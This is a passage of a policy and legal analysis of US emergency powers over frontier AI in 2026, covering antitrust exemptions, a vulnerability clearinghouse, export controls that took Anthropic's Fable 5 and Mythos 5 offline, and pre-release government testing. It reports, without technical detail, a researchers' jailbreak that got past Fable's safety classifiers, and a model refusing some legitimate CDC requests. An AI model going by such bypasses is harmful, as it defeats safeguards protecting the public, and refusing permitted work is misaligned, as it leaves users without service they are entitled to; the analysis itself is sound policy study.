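The subscribers have to show that the companies agreed to do something, and that they themselves lost something they had paid for. Supporting the same idea on the same day is weak evidence of an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that plaintiffs need facts suggesting one, not just similar behaviour. Even if the case fails, it has made the legal risk concrete, because the companies now have to defend statements they made openly. Their lawyers will probably be at least as cautious about private meetings.

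*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), proposed in June, would let companies share information about serious AI risks without breaching the antitrust laws. They could also coordinate a delay in training or release if they first notified the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in writing. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and exclusively for safety.

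Latta's text has some serious gaps. Companies would need no approval, and the exemption has no end date. The notices would stay secret, so customers might never learn why a model was late. The clause that rules out price-fixing and dividing up markets applies to information sharing but not to coordinated delays. Companies would also lack full protection, because they would lose their immunity if either agency decided they were acting in bad faith. The exemption requires only that AI has the potential to cause one of the listed harms, so it would always be available, even when there is no emergency.

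A separate House bill on the subject, introduced on 23 July, has five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026). Senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration treated as an attempt to keep out competitors. Critics of the large companies agreed. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed a different structure for safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a leading company would benefit from a rule that slows its competitors. That is a good reason to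 keep an exemption narrow and supervised, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether the law should treat an agreement between AI firms to slow the release of new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. One answer it offered was that no exemption is needed, because existing principles can already identify genuine, narrow cooperation. The experts also considered whether regulators should issue clearer guidance, and Felstead notes that the Justice Department and the FTC have already opened an inquiry into new guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Guidance would be quick and would tell companies what the agencies consider lawful, but subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue.

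A statute that ordered every developer to stop at a given danger threshold would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because developers would be obeying the law rather than agreeing among themselves to stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) moved in this direction in November by outlining legislation that includes limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Each company can carry out these measures alone, so they raise far fewer antitrust problems than a joint slowdown.

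### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

The United States already has an antitrust exception for emergencies. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 protects competitors that cooperate voluntarily under government supervision. It is much stricter than Latta's proposal.

| Feature | Latta's amendment | Section 708 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI has the potential to cause a listed harm | The president, or an official acting for the president, finds a possible direct threat to national defence |
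| Who starts it | The companies | The government |
| Role of antitrust officials | They receive notice of a planned delay and can sue to stop it | The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work |
| Meetings | No specific rules | A federal official chairs them and keeps a full record |
| End date | None | Five years, unless officials renew the agreement |

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 708 during the pandemic. Makers and distributors of medical supplies needed to compare stocks, orders and shortages, which competitors normally shouldn't do. FEMA's agreement with them took effect on 17 August 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency. The first detailed plan, on protective equipment, followed in December, and later plans covered test kits, drugs and medical gases. The agreement's five-year term ran until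 August 2025.

Five months is too slow for most AI emergencies. The Justice Department and the FTC were faster in 2020, when they promised to answer companies' questions about Covid projects within seven days. On 4 April the department told McKesson and several other distributors in a letter that it did not intend to challenge their work with FEMA to move supplies to hospitals. Such letters don't stop private lawsuits, so this one protected the companies less than section 708 would have.

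For AI, the government could combine the two by preparing a section 708 agreement in advance and activating it when needed. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement to share warnings about attacks on water or power systems would probably qualify. An agreement to slow AI development would be harder to fit under section 708, because officials have mostly used it to increase production or deliveries. It would also need a sponsor in an administration that has dismissed the companies' request.

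### The software vulnerability clearinghouse

Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that attackers can exploit, is the most developed US scheme for sharing AI-related security information. AI models can now find these flaws faster than many organisations can fix them. The June 2026 executive order therefore told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, working with security agencies and companies that volunteered. The White House launched it on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

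Companies and agencies report flaws to the clearinghouse, which is supposed to confirm that the flaws are real, keep several teams from scanning the same software, rank the flaws by urgency, and help distribute fixes. Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* quotes the clause of the order that assigns these tasks. The results go to defenders in the federal government and the private sector. The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and ranking flaws from several industries.

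Gold Eagle is voluntary and doesn't order anyone to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not named the participating companies, although it expected Anthropic to be one. It also had not specified which agency would run daily operations or how sensitive data would be protected. Protecting that data is especially important because a central list of unfixed flaws would be extremely valuable to an attacker.

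The White House built Gold Eagle on existing legal powers, so it doesn't lift any of the barriers to sharing. A cybersecurity lawyer warned in Pape (2026), *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, that a bank that reports a flaw in its own systems may be handing evidence to its regulator or to customers who later sue. The main protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share information about cyber threats under its rules. Arnold & Porter pointed out in June that this law had already lapsed once, in 2025, and that Congress had renewed it only until 30 September 2026. The clearinghouse opened eleven weeks before that date.

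Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported in August that outside experts considered the government's claims about the clearinghouse overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to fix first. That would still be useful, since a hospital with two technicians and 500 unfixed flaws mainly needs to know which ten to start with.

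Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the order's voluntary arrangements let a small group of companies and officials write rules that favour insiders. The article mostly discusses early access to models, but the clearinghouse could have the same problem if only well-connected companies learn about flaws early.

By early September, the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Department of War were managing Gold Eagle together, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). States and private groups had started their own schemes. A company that finds a serious flaw now has several places to report it, which could recreate the duplication the clearinghouse was meant to remove.

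## Export controls as an emergency power

Gold Eagle works only with companies that volunteer, whereas export controls let the Commerce Department impose a new legal duty on a single company within hours. Officials used them against Anthropic in June 2026. Export controls normally keep weapons and sensitive technology away from hostile countries, but the June order applied them to people sending questions to a chatbot.

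### How the controls work

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company that wants to send something abroad works through four questions:

1. **Is the item on the control list?** The list describes each controlled item and gives the reasons for controlling it. Most everyday goods are not on it.
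2. **Where is it going?** The same machine may need a licence for China but not for Canada.
3. **Who will use it, and for what?** Certain users and uses, such as missile programmes, can require a licence even for ordinary goods.
4. **Does a licence exception apply?** If so, the company can ship without applying, provided it keeps to the exception's conditions.

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, a chip company in Texas that shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa has exported them to India. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents.

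BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter is private and takes effect immediately, with no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and has often followed them with public rules. In August 2022, for instance, Nvidia received a letter about its most advanced AI chips, and a public rule came out six weeks later.

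"Is informed" letters are fast partly because fewer agencies have to approve them. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the letters don't need those departments' approval (S&P Global, 2026).

### Three carve-outs

Export and sanctions law also contains exceptions that relax the rules, because broad controls would otherwise block harmless or useful activity. The most important one for research generally exempts published technology and software, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, such as a journal article or a free download. Some encryption software qualifies only if its developer has notified the government.

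Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats this exclusion as a plausible defence for Anthropic, because the public could use Fable 5. But Anthropic had kept the weights secret, so customers couldn't copy the model or pass it on. The exclusion fits models with downloadable weights much better. Oddly, this means a developer that publishes its weights may escape controls that apply to one that keeps its model on its own servers.

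Licence exceptions are narrower. One exception for encryption software let companies export certain products to private users in nearly every country, but not Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. Exports to government users in many other countries still needed a licence.

The Treasury issues humanitarian general licences under its sanctions system, which is separate from export controls. A general licence lets anyone who meets its terms do something that sanctions normally forbid, without applying first. Three days after the earthquakes of February 2023, the Treasury issued one for relief work in Syria. It lasted 180 days and excluded imports of Syrian oil and dealings with most other sanctioned people. The licence therefore had a specific trigger, clear limits and an end date. However, a general licence can't force a bank that is worried about sanctions to process the payments.

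### From release to shutdown

Anthropic and the government already distrusted each other. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic had also been giving selected organisations access to an earlier Mythos model so they could find and fix flaws in their software. The government approved a list of 111 organisations, but *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecoms company when officials asked, but the National Security Agency was reportedly already pushing for emergency export controls.

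On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including filters called classifiers that block risky cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. The US and UK governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to the policy institute CEPA.

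Amazon's researchers then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else. They sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

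Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not explain. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreigner anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

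Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and both models were offline worldwide by about 10 p.m. The letter didn't forbid Americans to use the models, but its nationality rule led to the complete withdrawal that officials had asked for that afternoon.

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. By 16 June the talks had stalled. Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, including what evidence the government had, whether other models could do the same things, and who could restore access. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office,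 lists the questions.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

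Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a review by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time offline at 18 days. By the time Fable returned, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

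In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made four commitments:

- to give government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release;
- to investigate serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and notify the government;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research;
- to work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary security standard.

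Neither side published a formal agreement. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded the government to lift the controls.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

In the letter, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Officials also told reporters that the bypass unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said it made a cyber weapon operable. An official told Axios that the government had not restricted other companies' models because none of them matched Mythos.

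Officials also objected to Anthropic's response to the report. They said the company had dismissed it as an isolated problem instead of fixing the flaw or pausing access, and that export controls were a last resort. One official told Fox Business that the company's behaviour had destroyed trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Kessler later denied that the order was based on a phone call and said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models.

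Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the technique had found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so no developer could release a model if one narrow bypass were enough to recall it. A source close to the company said Anthropic had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix a problem.

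Both accounts of that Friday could be true. Anthropic might have been willing to fix the flaw but unwilling to withdraw a new product within 90 minutes based on a phone call. Officials who believed that attackers could already use the bypass would reasonably have found that answer inadequate.

The public evidence on the bypass favours Anthropic. The company later reported that several less capable models had found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. But Anthropic had given her the report, and the company had a strong financial interest in calling the problem small. The government has not published a technical assessment to compare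 with Anthropic's.

Officials may also have worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* describes a report of such access, but the report relied on one source. An excerpt of the letter doesn't mention the issue, and Anthropic says officials never raised it. If the report was true, it would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users were trusted partners and had no need to bypass Fable's safeguards.

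Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic over the Pentagon dispute, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that easier to believe by publicly celebrating the order. Sacks denied any connection (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). In August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's blacklisting had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). However, a divided appeals panel allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

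Neither ruling settles why Commerce acted in June. OpenAI also restricted a release that month at the government's request, which suggests officials were worried about more than one company.

Others thought Anthropic had invited the order. The company had spent months describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) quotes a security researcher who argued that a government will eventually believe such warnings. That explains why officials were alarmed, but a developer that expects its warnings to count against it will be less candid next time.

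### Is answering a request an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) analyses the two legal provisions that Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they say the section requires.

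The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown considers the risk plausible, given the models' reported abilities, but found no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

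The government could reply that spies rarely sign up from China. They might use a front company in Germany or a student in California, and Anthropic was already trying to block users in hostile countries. This is a reasonable argument for looking beyond those countries, but a spy could also recruit an American, and the letter left Americans free to use the models.

Both provisions apply only if there is an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things Commerce might be trying to control.

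| What Commerce might control | Whom it would affect | Main legal problem |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Certain dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive them | Commerce must link the information to a controlled item, and the letter named none |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Commerce has treated remote computing as a service |

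Commerce's own opinions are the main evidence against the broadest theory. In an opinion on cloud computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) wrote that a company that lets customers use its computers is not exporting anything, because it ships them no goods, software or technology. The company therefore didn't have to ask about its customers' nationality. In a 2011 opinion, the bureau took a similar view of cloud companies' foreign technical staff, according to a presentation by Burns (2013).

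A third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), dealt with customers who use a program on an American server without downloading it. BIS again found no export of software, but said there might be an export of technology, which under the regulations includes certain technical information. This helps the government because, if a model gives a foreign user detailed instructions for building a controlled device, Anthropic's servers have sent that person information that may need a licence.

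The older opinions also don't fit AI models exactly. A cloud customer in 2009 brought its own data and ran a program on somebody else's computer, whereas a model writes new information in response to a question. This difference supports controls on particular answers, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic would need a licence before helping a Canadian with an ordinary task such as writing a cover letter.

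The Harvard Law Review essay identifies another problem with the broad theory. The deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not enough. A user who receives a model's answers never sees its weights or source code. The government could point to distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. With enough answers, a foreign laboratory might copy some of Fable's abilities without obtaining its weights.

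The essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its machine-readable version. Programmers can sometimes do this, but the deemed-export rule still doesn't cover the machine-readable version. The comparison weakens the distillation argument but doesn't quite defeat it, since distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code. Even so, the argument would justify limits on bulk use better than a ban on individual questions.

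A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The House passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law when Lutnick withdrew the order. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a bill to confirm a power an agency arguably already has.

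Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein called its legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that remote use counts as an export. Commerce's argument for the order it issued is weak, though it has a respectable argument for controlling specific dangerous answers.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

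Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, built its platform around Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington to have the order cancelled, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion said that every day without Fable 5 made it less likely to survive, according to Thubron, in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also relied on a provision of a separate emergency statute that bars controls on "informational materials".

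Legion's case was difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the law normally used to challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff generally has to show that officials acted outside their powers or violated the Constitution. Lutnick then withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so there was no order left for a court to cancel. No court appears to have ruled on Legion's claims.

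A judge can sometimes hear a challenge to an order that has ended if the government is likely to repeat what it did. Kessler's testimony would help Legion show this, because he said companies now know that BIS has tools to limit the spread of models if they don't follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409. But if each order ends before a court can rule, officials can keep using the power without anyone having settled whether it is legal.

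### The order and the six parts of an exception

| Part | The June order |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, with no published test |
| Decision-maker | The commerce secretary, without required sign-off from other departments |
| Action | Required a licence for every foreigner, which led Anthropic to cut off everyone |
| Limits | Two named models, but no limit by country, type of user or purpose |
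| End date | None |
| Later review | None required |

The order named a decision-maker and took effect quickly, but it was weak in nearly every other respect. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the licence requirement applied "until further notice". Anthropic could have applied for licences, but the controls would have continued indefinitely unless Lutnick acted.

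Without a published test, it was also hard to tell whether the government was treating companies equally. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, argued that if advanced cyber abilities were the problem, officials should have been preparing letters to other developers. Officials believed Mythos was in a class of its own, which would explain the different treatment, but other developers couldn't check what the threshold was or whether their next model would cross it.

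Commerce could have acted more carefully without a new law. Mayer Brown suggests 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for items that officials haven't yet classified. Commerce needs the agreement of the State and Defense departments to use it, and a control expires after a year unless officials extend it. In January 2020 Commerce used this category for AI software that analyses satellite images. The category would have given every developer the same published description of what the government wanted to control, though it wouldn't have settled whether remote use is an export.

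### What the speed achieved

The models went offline about a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent and less than five hours after the letter arrived. No ordinary federal rule could have worked that fast. If attackers had been about to use the bypass against banks or power grids, the quick shutdown might have prevented enormous damage.

How much harm the order prevented depends largely on whether attackers had other tools. If older models could find the same flaws, as Anthropic reported, attackers could switch to those, and the order prevented very little. If officials were right that the bypass gave access to Mythos's full abilities, the order may have prevented much more. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had shown it a bypass that had led to harm, but three days without known harm isn't strong evidence of safety.

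The order gave the government bargaining power. Anthropic built a new classifier in less than three weeks and promised officials more access to future models. It might have done some of this anyway, since it already worked with government testers and began investigating the bypass immediately. But officials had found Anthropic hard to persuade on the morning of 12 June, and the negotiations went very differently once its best models were offline.

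Customers lost access to both models without warning. Defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, even though the government had wanted many of them to use such a model to find flaws before criminals did. Critics quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Anthropic's foreign researchers also lost access, including some who might have helped fix the problem.

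Foreign customers learned that an American official could switch off a product they relied on. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the idea that Washington had deliberately aimed a "kill switch" at Europe, but customers have reason to want a backup whatever the motive. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a former head of US export controls warns that overly strict controls push buyers towards other countries' technology, as happened with satellites and encryption, while overly loose ones let rivals obtain American technology. He sees no clearly better choice.

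Even without a new statute, the government could have spared many of the defenders. Lutnick's second letter showed that Commerce could exempt named partners, and officials had approved 111 organisations only weeks earlier. The first letter could have exempted those the government still trusted. Anthropic's later additions to the list may have made officials want to recheck every name, but they could have left out only the doubtful ones at first and added them later.

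A prepared procedure could have handled the bypass in stages:

1. Amazon sends its report to Anthropic and a government testing team at the same time.
2. The team tries the technique on Fable and on several other models overnight. It asks how much the bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic has since proposed these four criteria for a shared industry framework.
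3. If the bypass gives attackers a real advantage, officials order Anthropic to send cybersecurity requests to an older model while it works on a fix. Other users keep Fable, and vetted defenders keep Mythos.
4. If attackers are already using the bypass or the restriction fails, officials stop Fable for a fixed period and give written reasons.

This would probably have protected the public about as well as the June order if Anthropic's account of the bypass is correct. It would have been riskier if officials were right, because Amazon's researchers had got past the classifiers that recognise cybersecurity requests. The testing team would have needed authority to skip the third stage and enough staff to test several models on a Thursday night.

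## Giving defenders and governments access to restricted models

If vetted defenders are to be exempt from a restriction, someone has to choose them. The choice is hard because finding a software flaw takes much the same skill whether the finder wants to fix it or exploit it. A model that can search a water utility's control software for weaknesses is useful both to the utility's engineers and to people who want to cut off the water. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409 as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack.

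Withholding a model that can find software flaws from everyone leaves those flaws in place until another developer's model finds them. Releasing it to everyone favours attackers at first, because they need only one flaw they can exploit, while defenders have to write a fix, test it and get thousands of customers to install it. Early access gives defenders a head start, but only until attackers get a comparable model.

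### Choosing the defenders

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme that offered its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let outsiders use the model, and later gave government partners access. News outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were using Mythos, and that the White House budget office was drafting protocols for other agencies.

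OpenAI's programme began at the government's request. On 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 only to "a small group of trusted partners" and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news, because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, so other customers waited at least 12 days.

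Each additional partner increases the chance of a leak. For illustration, if every organisation had a 0.2% chance per month of letting an attacker use its access, the 111 organisations the government approved for Mythos would have about a 20% chance of at least one leak in a month (1 − 0.998^111). With 161 organisations, roughly the total after Anthropic's reported additions, the chance would be about 28%. The extra 50 are worth admitting only if they fix enough flaws that the first 111 would have missed to outweigh the added risk.

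Access to a restricted model should go first to people who maintain widely used software, including volunteers. If a company fixes a flaw in a program that 3,000 hospitals use, all of those hospitals can benefit without using the model themselves. A utility with unusual control software has a good claim to access later, since nobody else is likely to check that software.

Small organisations could easily miss out because they have few security staff and no contacts at the big developers. The executive order, published in the Federal Register, tells the government's cybersecurity agency to make access easier for state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. This includes access to the most capable models "where appropriate", though a rural hospital might still need technical staff more than access to a model.

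Sometimes a defender already has access to a model but its safeguards block some of the defender's work, so the exception needed is looser safeguards. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's main model, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to adapt the service to the agency's work.

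It is easier to show that defenders used these programmes than that they benefited from them. The court's account of Mythos covers which agencies adopted it, but not how many flaws they fixed. A count of flaws found would not show a benefit either, because defenders benefit only once somebody fixes the flaws.

### Government testing before release

US officials were testing unreleased models long before the executive order. The Commerce Department's testing office, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had public agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Tillipman (2026) reports in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, and that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments.

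The order instead had the NSA make the main decision, using the classified benchmark. A developer can ask whether a model it is building will be covered. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days end when the partners get access, and the order sets no maximum length for the partner stage, so it doesn't limit how long the public has to wait. It also doesn't specify what makes a partner trusted, or what officials should do if they find something alarming.

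Tillipman points out that nothing in the order stops the NSA's director from designating a model without a request from its developer. Officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", and the order gives developers no right to challenge the result.

Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, because developers could train a model to do well on them and attackers could learn from them. But officials could still publish the standard. For example, they could announce that a model counts as covered if it can break into a typical company network without human help. Tillipman wants CAISI to publish the standard and the testing methods, with the NSA supplying threat intelligence in a secret annex. The government appears to have moved toward more secrecy instead. About a week after Trump signed the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies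 put the order into effect.

Little is known about the framework that agencies finished in August, which the White House does not plan to publish. It covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Companies submit these models voluntarily, and the government reviews them under agreed security terms, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. The framework expressly leaves open models unrestricted after release.

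As of December 2026, the United States has a finished procedure for its most capable models, but outsiders know it mainly through news reports. The procedure was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Does the framework work as a licence?

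Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, which argues that the framework is effectively a licence. The think tank is a frequent critic of the administration. The article bases this claim on the timing of events. On 2 June, Trump signed an order that promised no licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited its own release at officials' request and launched broadly only after they agreed.

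The article warns that secret rules could let an administration give its own party's national committee early access to a powerful model and refuse the other party, or hold back one company's release to help a competitor. Both examples are hypothetical, but outsiders would find either one hard to detect.

The administration answers that the order authorises no mandatory licence and that companies choose whether to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the order, and Altman said it struck the right balance. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to be cautious with GPT-5.6. But the export-control chief's July warning to companies that ignore the voluntary process weakens the administration's answer.

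Federal purchasing could add pressure on developers to have their models reviewed, without threats. An agency can give a bidder extra credit for using a model that has been through the government's review. If enough agencies do this, review becomes a practical requirement for selling to them. Tillipman cites FedRAMP, a security programme for cloud services that began as guidance, became necessary for federal sales, and was later written into law. Contractors can also pass the requirement on to their suppliers, so it may reach a developer that has never signed a government contract.

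Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the framework is too weak because it can't bind a developer that is reckless, is controlled by a hostile state, or changes its mind. According to the article, cybersecurity is a good place to start with mandatory review, because testers can check fairly objectively whether a model exploits a flaw.

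Both criticisms can be right. A company that depends on federal contracts and fears another export order has strong reasons to treat an official's request as a command, while a Chinese laboratory that publishes its model weights can ignore such requests. Companies in that position also lack the protections of an ordinary licence, such as published criteria, a deadline for a decision, written reasons and an appeal.

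### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025 under a policy that allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. That autumn it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for either.

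On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Congress passed the Act in 1950 for the Korean War. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) summarises its main parts. Title I lets the president require companies to put certain contracts ahead of their other work. Title III provides loans and subsidies to expand production. Title VII includes powers to collect information and to approve the voluntary agreements between competitors that FEMA used during Covid. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to cover emergency preparedness. Trump used Title I in 2020 to direct companies such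 as General Motors to make ventilators.

An order about an AI model could take at least three forms, and they get harder to justify:

- **Priority.** The developer serves the military before other customers, on its usual terms. This is closest to what Title I has always done.
- **New terms.** The developer supplies the same model but gives up its usage policy. This is what Hegseth wanted.
- **A new product.** The developer retrains the model so that it stops refusing certain requests.

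Commerce Department rules generally let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term, and that a Claude retrained to drop its refusals was a product it didn't sell. The government could have replied that the Act also lets the president allocate services on conditions the president considers necessary, and that the department can override its own grounds for rejection.

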